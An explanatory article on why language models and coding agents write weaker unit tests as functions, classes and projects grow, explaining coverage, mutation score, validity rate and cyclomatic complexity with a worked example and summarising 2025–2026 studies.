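# Code-length degradation: why language models test and write larger programs less well

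## What do coverage, mutation score and code size measure?

Code-length degradation is the tendency of large language models to write weaker tests, and less reliable code, as the software they work on grows. The phrase is a description, not an established term. A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including code, one small piece at a time. Programmers now give such models entire projects to build or translate. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* that much of the trust in this work depends on passing tests, which the models often write too. Any claim about degradation therefore depends on how researchers score a set of tests and measure program size. Most of the scores are long-standing software engineering measures, and each is incomplete.

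### Unit tests and oracles

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program and checks the result. That part, the unit under test, may be a function, a class (a bundle of data with the functions that work on it) or, in some studies, a whole project. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and makes the call, and an oracle, which states the correct result. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if some condition does not hold. In the survey's example, a test of the function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix supplies the numbers and calls the function, and the oracle checks what comes back. Many programmers split the prefix in two and lay a test out as Arrange, Act, Assert. *Beyond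 Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to sort the weaknesses of model-written tests. A test suite is all the tests for one piece of software.

A programmer can often write the test prefix from reading the code. Writing the oracle also requires knowing what the code should do, and the programmer can't rely on the code for that because it may be wrong.

Take a small function that computes the price of an order:

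```python
def price(base, member, bulk, express):
    total = base
    if member:
        total = total - 10
    if bulk:
        total = total - 20
    if express:
        total = total + 15
    return total
```

Members get 10 off, bulk orders get 20 off, and express delivery adds 15. The three "if" conditions are independent, so each can be true or false regardless of the others. On a base price of 100, a member's bulk order with express delivery costs 85, and an order with none of the three costs 100.

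### Line coverage and branch coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once when the tests run:

$$\text{line coverage} = \frac{\text{executed lines}}{\text{executable lines}} \times 100\%$$

The body of the price function has eight executable lines. A single test with all three conditions true runs all eight, so line coverage is 100%. A test with all three conditions false skips the adjustments and runs five lines, or 62.5%.

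Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, call line coverage a weak criterion on its own, since a suite can score high while it follows a single path through the conditions. The all-true test does exactly that. Branch coverage is stricter, because it counts the outcomes of decisions:

$$\text{branch coverage} = \frac{\text{executed branches}}{\text{all branches}} \times 100\%$$

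Three "if" statements have six possible outcomes. A test in which all three conditions are true exercises three of them, so branch coverage is 50%. With a second test in which all three conditions are false, line and branch coverage are both 100%.

The two tests still leave most of the function's behaviour untried. A path is one route from the first line to the return. Each independent "if" doubles the number of paths, so three of them give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the tests follow only two. If the programmer swapped the discounts by mistake, so that members got 20 off and bulk orders got 10, the all-true order would still cost 85 and the all-false order 100, so both tests would pass. But a member placing an ordinary order would pay 80 instead of 90. The fault changes the price only on the four paths where exactly one of the two discounts applies, and the tests follow none of them.

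Published coverage figures also depend on which tests the researchers let into the count. Pasternak and colleagues keep only the tests that pass, drop those that pass only in the company of other tests, and give the suite a zero if nothing passes. Shi and colleagues note that a test with a wrong assertion can add to coverage even though it fails. The same suite could get quite different figures under these two rules. (In other research on language models, "coverage" has an unrelated meaning: the share of problems that at least one of many sampled answers solves.)

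### Mutation score

Coverage records which code ran, but not whether any test would have caught a wrong result. Mutation testing tries to measure that. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants}} \times 100\%$$

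Pasternak and colleagues edit code by flipping comparisons, swapping plus and minus, negating conditions and changing numbers. They take a fixed sample of at most 120 edits per project and discard any that do not compile.

Six edits of this kind are possible in the price function. Three each swap the plus or minus sign in a different adjustment, and the other three each negate a different condition. If the all-true test asserts that the price is exactly 85, it kills all six mutants, because they return 105, 125, 55, 95, 105 and 70. If it asserts only that the price is below 100, three survive. If the programmer deletes all the assertions, the tests still run every line and every branch, but they pass on every mutant.

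| Tests on the price function | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Paths | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true, exact price asserted | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| All true, "below 100" asserted | 8 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| All false, exact price asserted | 5 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Both calls, exact prices asserted | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
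| Both calls, nothing asserted | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |

The zero in the bottom row doesn't account for crashes. None of the six edits makes this function crash, but on real code some edits do, and then even a test without assertions fails. Pasternak and colleagues count a crash or a hang as a kill. Shi and colleagues don't count these accidental kills, because they want to measure how good the oracles are. Pasternak and colleagues also use a blunter check for empty tests. They replace every function body with a stub that does nothing, and call the share of tests that still pass the vacuous-test rate. This rate averaged 10.7% for the human-written suites in their 240 open-source projects, so it would be unrealistic to expect zero from a model.

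In practice, coverage and mutation score differ enough to matter. Al-Ahmad and colleagues had ten model configurations write test suites for 100 Python classes, using four different prompts. Line and branch coverage was at or near the ceiling for every combination, so it barely separated one configuration from another. Average mutation scores varied more, though still not widely, from 90.2% to 96.2%.

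A suite with a perfect mutation score can still miss a fault, as the swapped discounts show. The swap takes two edits, and most mutation testing makes one at a time, so a suite with exact prices for the all-true and all-false orders scores 6 of 6 but misses the fault. Researchers disagree about how well the score tracks real bugs. Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *TESTGENEVAL*, a benchmark of test writing for real Python files, prefer it to coverage because earlier studies found that it correlates best with the detection of real faults. Shi and colleagues cite a replication study in which coverage and mutation score both tracked fault detection only under restricted conditions. A low mutation score is good evidence that a suite is weak, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is strong.

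### Validity rate

A test can also simply be wrong. If a model forgets the delivery charge and asserts that the all-true order costs 70, the test fails on a correct function. The validity rate is the share of generated tests that pass on a correct implementation:

$$\text{validity rate} = \frac{\text{tests that compile, run and pass}}{\text{generated tests}} \times 100\%$$

*YATE* (2025), a study of test repair, reports typical results for a model that gets one plain request per class. The model generated 3,232 tests, of which 2,865 compiled and 1,633 passed, a validity rate of 50.5%. Most of the invalid tests compiled but did not pass. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (2025), which presents a test generator for Java, reports the same ratio as a "success rate" of 69.88% (14,190 valid tests out of 20,305).

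Results depend heavily on what counts as success. When Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o, then a leading model, write whole test suites, at least one test passed for 64.0% of the files, but the entire suite passed for only 7.5%. A longer suite has more chances to contain a mistake, so counting only suites that pass in full penalises a model for writing more tests. Al-Ahmad and colleagues instead measure the share of classes whose suite completes mutation testing.

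### Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity

The usual measure of program size is lines of code. It is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on the programming language and the code's layout, and it ignores how many decisions the code contains. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) objected to rules that limited modules to 50 lines or two pages, because a 50-line program with 25 consecutive "if" statements may have 33.5 million distinct paths.

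His alternative, cyclomatic complexity, starts from a drawing of the program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. The complexity is

$$V(G) = E - N + 2P$$

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The price function has seven blocks: the opening line together with the "if" on membership, the two other "if" lines, the three adjustments, and the return. Each "if" has two edges leading out and each adjustment has one, which makes nine. So V(G) = 9 − 7 + 2 = 4.

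For ordinary structured code, the complexity is simply the number of decisions plus one, which also gives 4 here. A compound condition such as "if member and bulk" counts as two decisions. For a collection of functions, P is the number of functions and the formula gives the sum of their complexities, so a project can have a very high total even if none of its functions is difficult.

The 4 counts the function's linearly independent paths, a term from linear algebra, rather than all 8 of its paths. If each path is written as a list of how many times it uses each edge, four paths (the plain, member-only, bulk-only and express-only orders) are enough to build all the others by addition and subtraction. For instance, the all-true path equals the sum of the three single-condition paths minus twice the plain path. In *Structured Testing*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and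 Technology, Watson and McCabe (1996) recommend that programmers test one such set of paths for every function, which takes at least V(G) tests. On the price function this catches the swapped discounts, because any four independent paths must include one where the membership and bulk decisions differ, and that path produces the wrong price.

Length and complexity tend to rise together in everyday code, although they don't have to. Watson and McCabe show a 282-line function with complexity 1 and a 30-line function with complexity 28. But when Shi and colleagues sampled Java functions from a large public collection and selected those with a complexity of 8 or more, the top 5%, the selected functions had a median complexity of 10 and a median length of 35 lines. A low-complexity comparison set had a median complexity of 1 and a median length of 3 lines. A study that reports a decline with "complexity"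 has therefore usually measured a decline with length too, and vice versa.

The size that researchers consider large also depends on the unit under test. Shi and colleagues treat a function of a few dozen lines as demanding. Jain and colleagues use whole files and give their average length as 782 lines in one place and 1,157 in another. Pasternak and colleagues sort whole projects into small (up to 1,000 lines), medium (1,000 to 5,000) and large (5,000 to 10,000), and acknowledge that their collection contains nothing on the scale of a big company's code.

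### Reading code, writing code, and coding agents

Long code can be hard for a model to read or to write. To test an existing project, the model has to read and understand the unit under test, then write the test suite. To build or change a program, it may receive only a few sentences of instruction, and the long text is its own output. Researchers usually judge that output with tests the model did not write. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced changes that human developers had made to open-source projects with a model's versions and reran each project's test suite. A manual inspection of 212 changes showed that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code, so tests written by humans can be weak oracles too. Testing can also require a lot of writing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote an average of 2,277 lines of tests per project for Pasternak and colleagues,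 in a collection where the median project had 1,688 lines.

How the model works matters just as much. In a single model call, researchers give the model a prompt containing the unit under test and some instructions, and it returns a test file without being able to run the tests first. Al-Ahmad and colleagues used single calls, as did Jain and colleagues. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, opening files, editing code, running commands and using the output to decide what to do next. Pasternak and colleagues deleted the human tests from each project and told three agents to write new ones. The agents could run everything but had no internet access. Claude Code took an average of 68 such actions per project, Cursor 67 and OpenAI's Codex 18.

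An agent that can run its tests can also repair or delete the ones that fail. In that experiment, 0.17% of the tests in Cursor's suites were invalid, and the other two agents had practically none. The validity rate is therefore almost useless for judging agents, although it is very useful for judging a single model call. Coverage and especially mutation score matter more for agents.

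## How much does coverage fall when a model tests longer or more complex functions and classes?

Most of the evidence on size comes from studies that measure coverage from single model calls, or from tools that wrap a few calls in a simple repair loop, and compare it with the length or complexity of the function or class under test. Coverage is usually lower on larger code, but the size of the drop varies widely between studies. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, or are small open-weight models that were never among the strongest, so the results are better evidence of how coverage falls with size than of the coverage a model would reach today.

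### Branch coverage as complexity rises

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*. They collected 3,909 Python functions from The Stack v2, a public archive of open-source code, and called the collection ULT. Every function has a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 and can run without the rest of its project. They dropped any function whose tests they could find in the archive, since a model may have memorised those tests in training. Twelve open-weight models, with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, each wrote five tests per function. The researchers first asked for one test, then repeatedly showed the model its earlier tests and asked for a different one.

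Across the twelve models, the five tests covered an average of 45.10% of lines and 30.22% of branches. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, covered only 39.29% of branches. Coverage rose slowly with more tests, and after 20 tests per function, every model was still below 60% on both measures.

When Huang and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity, branch coverage fell for all twelve models as complexity rose. They give their most detailed figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from Alibaba. They also ran this model on TestEval, an older benchmark of 210 Python solutions to puzzles from the programming site LeetCode.

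| Benchmark | Cyclomatic complexity | Branch coverage after five tests |
|---|---|---|
| ULT | 10 to 20 | 42.95% |
| ULT | 20 to 30 | 37.48% |
| ULT | 80 to 90 | 2.40% |
| TestEval | 10 to 15 | 91.25% |
| TestEval | 15 to 20 | 87.90% |
| TestEval | 25 to 30 | 91.67% |

Coverage drops by a modest 5.5 points between the two lowest ULT groups. Some of this drop would occur even if the tests were equally good in both groups, because a function with twice as many branches still gets only five tests.

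The 2.40% is much more striking, but it must rest on very few functions. Nothing in ULT has a complexity above 82, so the top group spans only three values (80, 81 and 82) in a collection with a median of 12 and a mean of 14.87. A few unusual functions could produce that figure on their own. It is also too low to be explained only by tests missing the rarer cases. A function of complexity 81 has 80 decisions and up to 160 branches, and 2.40% of 160 is fewer than four. Tests that reach so few branches have probably crashed or returned near the top of the function.

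Cyclomatic complexity alone is a poor guide to coverage, and the kind of function seems to matter more. At a complexity between 10 and 20, the model covers about 90% of the branches in TestEval's puzzle solutions and 43% in ULT's real-world functions. That gap is more than eight times the drop between the two lowest ULT groups. CodeLlama-7B, an older model from Meta, shows a similar gap, with close to 70% on TestEval and less than 30% on ULT. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models memorized tests for the LeetCode puzzles, and coverage was higher on a companion benchmark to ULT that includes functions with leaked tests.

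The absolute coverage levels on ULT also need some caution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averages 35.75% coverage over the whole benchmark, which is lower than its coverage in either of the two groups that must contain most of the functions, so the average and the grouped figures may not count the same functions. In a separate comparison of prompts, which appears to use the same five-test procedure, the model covers only 15.91% of branches.

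In Java, coverage starts to fall at much lower complexity. In *Seed&Steer*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured an existing tool, ChatTester, on 8,192 public methods (functions that belong to a class) from five open-source projects. ChatTester has a model describe what a method is for, write tests for it, and repair them using the compiler's error messages. About 85% of the methods had a complexity of 1 to 3, and the tool generally handled these well. Between 4 and 10, both line and branch coverage typically fell below 50%, and to around 20% in the worst cases. ULT starts at a complexity of 10, so it leaves out the whole range where this drop appeared.

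Researchers also mean very different things by "complex". *TestWeaver* (2025), which presents another test generator, treats complexity values above 50 as hard and puts everything from 1 to 50 into a single group, so its results would not show the drop between 3 and 4.

### Tests that do not run, and tests that reach little

An average coverage of 30% can come about in two quite different ways. The tests may run for every function but visit only 30% of the branches. Or they may fail to run for half of the functions, because of a compile error or a bad import, and visit 60% of the branches in the other half. If a unit whose tests do not run counts as zero, then

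$$\text{average coverage} = \text{share of units whose tests run} \times \text{reach}$$

where reach is the average coverage of the units whose tests do run.

When Al-Ahmad and colleagues tested models on 100 Python classes in 2026, coverage was lost almost entirely because test suites did not run. With its most reliable prompt, GPT-5.2 (set to medium reasoning) wrote a working suite for 84 classes, and those suites covered 99.53% of lines on average. With its least reliable prompt, DeepSeek Reasoner wrote a working suite for only 7 classes, with average line coverage of 99.76%. If classes without a working suite count as 0%, average coverage over all 100 classes is 83.6% for GPT-5.2 and 7.0% for DeepSeek.

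Most of the failures by Anthropic's Claude models had the same trivial cause. The prompt gave a class name with the wrong capitalization, and the model copied it into the import line. Al-Ahmad and colleagues do not break their results down by class size, so their results don't show whether larger classes make either problem worse.

Zhou and colleagues do link both problems to properties of the code. They argue that whether a test compiles depends mostly on its prefix, the set-up part, while coverage depends on the number of decisions in the method. To measure how hard the set-up is, they define an initialization complexity:

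$$I = 0.1V + 0.1O + 0.4M + 0.4P$$

Here V is the number of variable declarations, O the number of objects to create, M the number of other method calls that must come first, and P the number of parameters, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The scores were then spread over a scale from 0 to 10. For methods scoring between 1 and 2, 86.58% of the tests compiled, compared with 10.72% for methods scoring between 9 and 10.

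That slope would probably be gentler on a new set of projects. Zhou and colleagues gave M and P the largest weights because these two had the strongest link with compilation failure in their own data, so a high score partly picks out methods they already knew to be troublesome.

Better evidence for the split between set-up and decisions comes from an experiment in which researchers helped the model with one problem at a time. To help with set-up, they showed it example calls to the method, taken from the surrounding code or from a conventional test generator. To help with decisions, they had it describe in plain language what triggers each branch. Dividing branch coverage by the share of tests that compile gives a rough estimate of how well the compiling tests reach the code's branches.

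| Model | Help with | Tests that compile | Branch coverage | Estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | nothing | 85.88% | 50.80% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | set-up | 95.54% | 59.70% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | branches | 87.95% | 61.65% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | nothing | 87.21% | 52.78% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | set-up | 98.03% | 48.82% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | branches | 85.68% | 68.09% | 79.5% |

Help with the set-up raised compilation by about ten points for both models, but reach rose only slightly with GPT-3.5 and fell with GPT-4o. Help with the branches barely changed compilation but raised reach by 11 and 19 points. Trouble with set-up and trouble with branches therefore look like separate weaknesses.

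The formula simplifies by giving every unit the same weight, whereas many coverage reports pool all the lines, which gives long units more weight. It also treats a test suite as either running completely or not at all, but a suite of ten tests may lose four to compile errors and still cover nearly as much, because the other six execute the same lines.

Running is also not the same as passing. Failing tests can still add to coverage, and on ULT they added a great deal. The first test that a model wrote for a ULT function was correct in 12.69% of cases, yet that one test covered 36.22% of lines on average. If only correct tests had counted, average coverage could not have exceeded 12.69%, even if each of them had covered its whole function. Well over half of the coverage at that stage must therefore have come from incorrect tests. (After five tests, accuracy was 12.57% according to the results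 table. The abstract gives 41.32%, which does not match.)

The two factors are also not independent. Units whose tests run are probably easier, so reach would be lower on the rest, and getting every test to run would raise coverage by less than the formula suggests. This may explain some of the fall in reach when GPT-4o got help with the set-up, because the additional tests that compiled were presumably for harder methods. It can't explain all of the fall, since total branch coverage fell as well.

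### Class length, dependencies and compilation

Conventional test generators also do worse on complex code, so at least part of the decline is not specific to language models. *Test Wars* (Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two such tools on 136 cases, each a single class, from 24 open-source Java projects. The classes ranged from 25 to 2,500 lines, with an average complexity of about 66. EvoSuite, a search-based tool, starts with simple tests, alters them repeatedly and keeps the versions that cover more. Kex uses symbolic execution, which works out what each condition requires of the inputs and then solves for inputs that satisfy it. The TestSpark plugin sent each class to GPT-4o and fed errors back to it. The researchers ran each tool ten times on every case.

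| Tool | Tests that compile | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 97.30% | 46.44% | 34.91% |
| Kex | 99.99% | 38.60% | 24.72% |
| GPT-4o | 57.97% | 38.13% | 24.63% |

GPT-4o nearly matched Kex on coverage even though 42% of its tests did not compile. On some classes, all of GPT-4o's tests compiled and its coverage equalled or beat that of the other tools. But compile errors were not its only problem. Its median branch coverage was only about 4% to 6%, so in half of the cases it covered almost no branches. EvoSuite's median was just as low, although nearly all of its tests compiled.

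Abdullin and colleagues also correlated coverage with features of the class. Coverage was lower for classes with higher cyclomatic complexity, to about the same degree for all three tools. The tools differed more on length and on internal dependencies, meaning the other classes from the same project that a class uses. GPT-4o's coverage correlated strongly with both, and Kex's correlated the least. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o's correlation with length, which is described as strong in the results section but moderate in the discussion. Long classes were still more of a handicap for GPT-4o than for the older tools.

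A model can fail on a long class simply because the class does not fit in its context window. The older GPT-4 could take in only a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at a time, and 1,229 of its 1,360 runs failed for this reason. GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, so length probably affects its results for some other reason.

However, 70 of the 136 cases come from one project, traccar, and 29 from another, jsoup. If long classes in those two projects are also unusually hard to set up, the correlation with length could partly reflect the habits of two groups of programmers.

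*Evaluating LLM-Generated Unit Tests with Mutation Testing*, which Cabral, Arruda and colleagues presented at a Brazilian software-quality conference in November 2025, found no significant effect of complexity. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each wrote five test suites for each of six Java classes, whose complexities ranged from 17 to 77. The rank correlation between complexity and the share of suites that compiled was 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for DeepSeek, so if anything, suites for more complex classes compiled more often. Every suite for the two most complex classes compiled, but none did for a class of complexity 35.

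This is weak evidence against a decline. With only six classes, a rank correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected only a nearly perfect relationship. The result also concerns compilation, which according to Zhou and colleagues depends on set-up rather than decisions. Cabral and colleagues suspect much the same, because the compile failures they saw seemed to involve constants that outside code cannot access and conversions between incompatible types.

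They also measured the share of mutants whose altered code the tests execute, which is closer to a measure of reach. They included only suites in which every test passed, which left 15 of GPT-4o's 30 suites and 4 of DeepSeek's. GPT-4o's suites executed 76.88% of the mutants in the class with complexity 17, 100% at 21, 85.74% at 57 and 67.38% at 77. The most complex class has the lowest share, but four classes are too few to establish a trend.

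### Complex functions and 2026 models

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported on tests that GPT-5.4 and three other models wrote for 895 complex Java functions, using four generation methods. Of the 14,320 resulting test files, 72.1% compiled, passed and contained real tests. Three of the four models usually produced a working test file, with failure rates of 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 17.5% for Gemma 4, a mid-sized open-weight model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, failed 65.3% of the time. More than a quarter of all the failures were empty placeholder files from one method, an external tool with a repair step, so the rates do not depend on the models alone.

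The tests did less well at reaching error-handling code. Java programs handle errors in "catch" blocks, which run only after something has gone wrong. When Shi and colleagues emptied a catch block, working test files usually failed to detect the change, scoring 0.100 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 showed the same kinds of gap on a comparison set of 700 short, simple functions, but the gaps were larger on the complex functions. The models already favour ordinary inputs over error cases in very short code, and complex code has more error cases to miss.

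## Do current coding agents still write weaker tests for larger projects?

In experiments from 2026, coding agents still wrote weaker tests for larger projects, even though they can run and repair their own tests and so avoid many of the problems seen in single model calls. The decline varies greatly between agents, and much of it doesn't show up in line coverage.

### Test suites for 240 whole projects

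Pasternak and colleagues published the most direct comparison in November 2026. They collected 80 open-source projects in each of Python, C++ and Rust. Each language has 30 small projects (up to 1,000 lines), 30 medium ones and 20 large ones (at least 5,000 lines), so a difference between the size bands can't come from an uneven mix of languages. Every project already had a human-written test suite that passed. The researchers renamed functions and variables and deleted most of the documentation to make it harder for the agents to recall those tests from training.

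After the human-written tests were deleted, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Cursor (Grok 4.6) each wrote new suites, with high reasoning effort and no token limit. Their instructions were to test every module's public behaviour, including error paths and edge cases, and to stop once they had finished and the whole suite passed, so each agent decided for itself how much testing was enough.

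| Tests written by | Mutation score, small | Medium | Large | Line coverage, small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.3% | 81.7% | 75.2% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Cursor | 85.2% | 78.6% | 64.7% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| Codex | 83.7% | 73.1% | 54.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% | 75.5% |
| Humans | 67.4% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 80.8% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

Mutation scores fell from small to large projects by 11.1 points for Claude Code, 20.5 for Cursor, 29.1 for Codex and 10.8 for the human-written test suites. The three agents scored almost the same on small projects, where Codex was 2.6 points behind Claude Code, but on large projects Codex was 20.6 points behind and slightly below the human-written suites. Codex's tests missed 16% of the mutants in small projects and 45% in large ones.

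Claude Code's average score was 14.5 points lower on C++ than on Python, so programming language affected its score at least as much as project size did.

Between small and medium projects, Claude Code's mutation score fell by 4.6 points, while its line coverage rose slightly, from 93.0% to 93.7%. A developer who looked only at coverage would conclude that Claude Code tests a medium project as well as a small one.

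A rough calculation separates the code that the tests never run from the faults that they run past without noticing:

$$\text{mutation score} \approx \text{line coverage} \times \text{detection}$$

Detection here means the share of mutants that the tests catch in the code they run. The formula assumes that mutants are spread evenly over the lines, so the results are estimates.

| Tests written by | Estimated detection, small | Medium | Large |
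|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.8% | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| Cursor | 91.9% | 85.2% | 73.9% |
| Codex | 89.5% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Humans | 83.4% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

For Claude Code and Cursor, about four fifths of the decline comes from tests catching a smaller share of the faults in the code they run. For Codex, about half comes from this, and the other half comes from code that its tests never run. On large projects, the human tests appear to catch a larger share of the faults in the code they run than Cursor's tests do, but Cursor still has the higher mutation score because its tests run more of the code.

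Empty tests do not seem to be the reason. The vacuous-test rate (the share of tests that still pass when every function body does nothing) was about the same on small and large projects for Claude Code and Codex, and rose by only three percentage points for Cursor. But a test that isn't vacuous can still check too little. For example, if a function should return a sorted list and the test checks only the list's length, the test will fail when the function does nothing but pass when it sorts in the wrong order.

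The agents also differed in how much more effort they put into larger projects. Claude Code spent an average of 9.5 minutes on a small project and 38 minutes on a large one, while Codex spent 1.5 and 2.7 minutes. Claude Code also wrote many more tests. Each model ran only in its own company's tool or, for Grok, in Cursor, so the experiment can't distinguish a weakness in the model from the effect of a tool that lets it stop early.

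### Do agents decline faster than human programmers?

Pasternak and colleagues conclude that test quality falls disproportionately for agents as projects grow. They base this on the average agent's lead in mutation score over the human test suite for the same project, which was 17.6 points on small projects (95% confidence interval 13.4 to 21.8), 16.2 on medium (11.6 to 20.8) and 8.3 on large (2.9 to 13.7). The intervals reflect uncertainty from chance in the choice of projects.

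The intervals for small and large projects overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the difference between them is due to chance. The two bands contain different projects, so their errors are independent, and the margin of error on the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins:

$$17.6 - 8.3 = 9.3, \qquad \sqrt{4.2^2 + 5.4^2} \approx 6.8$$

The lead therefore shrank by 9.3 points, with an interval from about 2.5 to 16.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. It shrank almost entirely between medium and large projects, since the leads on small and medium projects are statistically indistinguishable.

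However, the average combines different trends. As projects grew, Cursor and Codex declined much faster than the human suites did, while Claude Code declined at about the same rate. Claude Code was 18.9 points ahead of the humans on small projects, 20.1 on medium and 18.6 on large. Cursor's lead fell from 17.8 points to 8.1, and Codex went from 16.3 points ahead to 2.0 behind.

The claim also depends on the measure. The agents' average lead over the human suites in line coverage hardly changed, from 12.3 points on small projects to 11.5 on large ones. The researchers also had the language model Kimi K3 list important behaviours and edge cases for each project, and scored every suite against the list. On edge cases, the agents' lead shrank from 41.4 points to 25.9. On ordinary behaviours, it grew from 20.9 points to 26.0, because the human suites for larger projects covered far fewer of the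 listed behaviours. A list written by a language model may favour tests written by one, but that would raise the agents' scores in every size band.

The human-written test suites are also an inconsistent baseline, because their writers had no common instructions and some may never have aimed for complete tests. These suites' mutation scores also fall as projects get larger, which suggests that larger projects are harder for anyone to test thoroughly or that their maintainers accept less thorough testing.

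Pasternak and colleagues all work for Code Metal, a startup that sells translation of code between programming languages. It raised $125 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI code translation startup Code Metal reels in $125M at $1.25B valuation* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose agents are unreliable, most obviously in the part of the study on translating tests. The comparison by project size is less of a concern because it uses standard measures and the paper lists the exact version of each project, so other researchers can repeat it.

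### Tests written from a specification alone

The agents in that experiment could read the code and watch it run. A team building new software has no finished program to consult, so it would have to write tests from a description of what the program should do. The benchmark *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents only such a description and required a complete test suite.

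The benchmark has 165 command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. They range from 538 to 1.6 million lines, with a median of about 7,000, so half are larger than most of the projects in the other study. The applications and their reference tests come from an earlier benchmark, ProgramBench, for which an agent wrote the tests based on each project's own tests and the program's observed behaviour. The median application has 679 reference test functions.

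Egashira and colleagues had an agent write a specification of 10 to 50 sections that describes everything those tests check. Other agents then tried to build the program and write tests from the specification. Whenever the specification caused a failure, an agent corrected it. The median specification has 5,635 words.

The mutants are also unusual. An agent altered each program to break one particular requirement and, as far as possible, nothing else, whereas mutants are usually made by edits such as flipping a comparison or changing a number. For example, the specification of ast-grep, a code-search tool, requires its search command to accept several files, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one and missed it.

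Most of these mutants (73%) are each killed by exactly one reference test, so a suite needs a test close to that one to catch them. This makes them much harder to catch than the mutants in the 240-project study, and the two studies' scores are not comparable. A score of 55% here does not mean that the agent would catch only 55% of ordinary bugs.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by its own implementation |
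|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The last column comes from a separate task, in which each model built the application from the same specification. Claude Opus 5 got 91.8% of the tested behaviours right when it built the application, but its tests detected only 55.5% of the violations. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers preferred mutants that few tests kill, while the pass rate counts all the reference tests, including easy ones. Still, that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

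Unclear specifications don't explain the low scores either. When the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the finished program to run, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. More reasoning helped more, with the mutation score rising from 31.3% at the lowest effort setting tested to 46.5% at the highest.

Scores tended to be lower for longer specifications. Across 165 applications, the correlation between the number of sections and the mutation score was −0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval roughly −0.54 to −0.29) but only −0.16 for Claude Opus 5 (roughly −0.31 to −0.01). The number of sections therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in Sol's scores and less than 3% of the variation in Opus's. Egashira and colleagues write that agents struggle with large specifications, which is a fair description of Sol but a strong claim for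 Opus.

The number of sections is a crude measure of size. The agent that wrote the specifications was told to merge similar requirements and stay between 10 and 50 sections, so a program with ten times as many behaviours as a typical one can't have ten times as many sections. This compression probably weakens the correlation. Still, the 240-project study, by a different research group, measured size differently and also found that Sol's tests get much weaker as the software grows and Opus's get somewhat weaker.

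Real projects rarely have specifications this detailed. For 30 of the applications, the researchers replaced their own specifications with the developers' documentation, and Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### A large project or a large job

In both studies, the agent had to test the whole project, so a larger project also meant a larger job. Other studies look at small jobs inside existing projects. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) collected 746 tasks from the histories of open-source Java projects. In each task, a developer had just changed a few methods, and the agent had to write tests for the new behaviour. A test counted as a success only if it passed on the new version of the code and failed on the old one.

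The best agent succeeded in 77.5% of these tasks, so it could usually write tests that detected a small change in an existing codebase. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were not the newest models. The agents did noticeably worse on the most recent tasks, so some of their success on older ones may come from having seen the projects in training.

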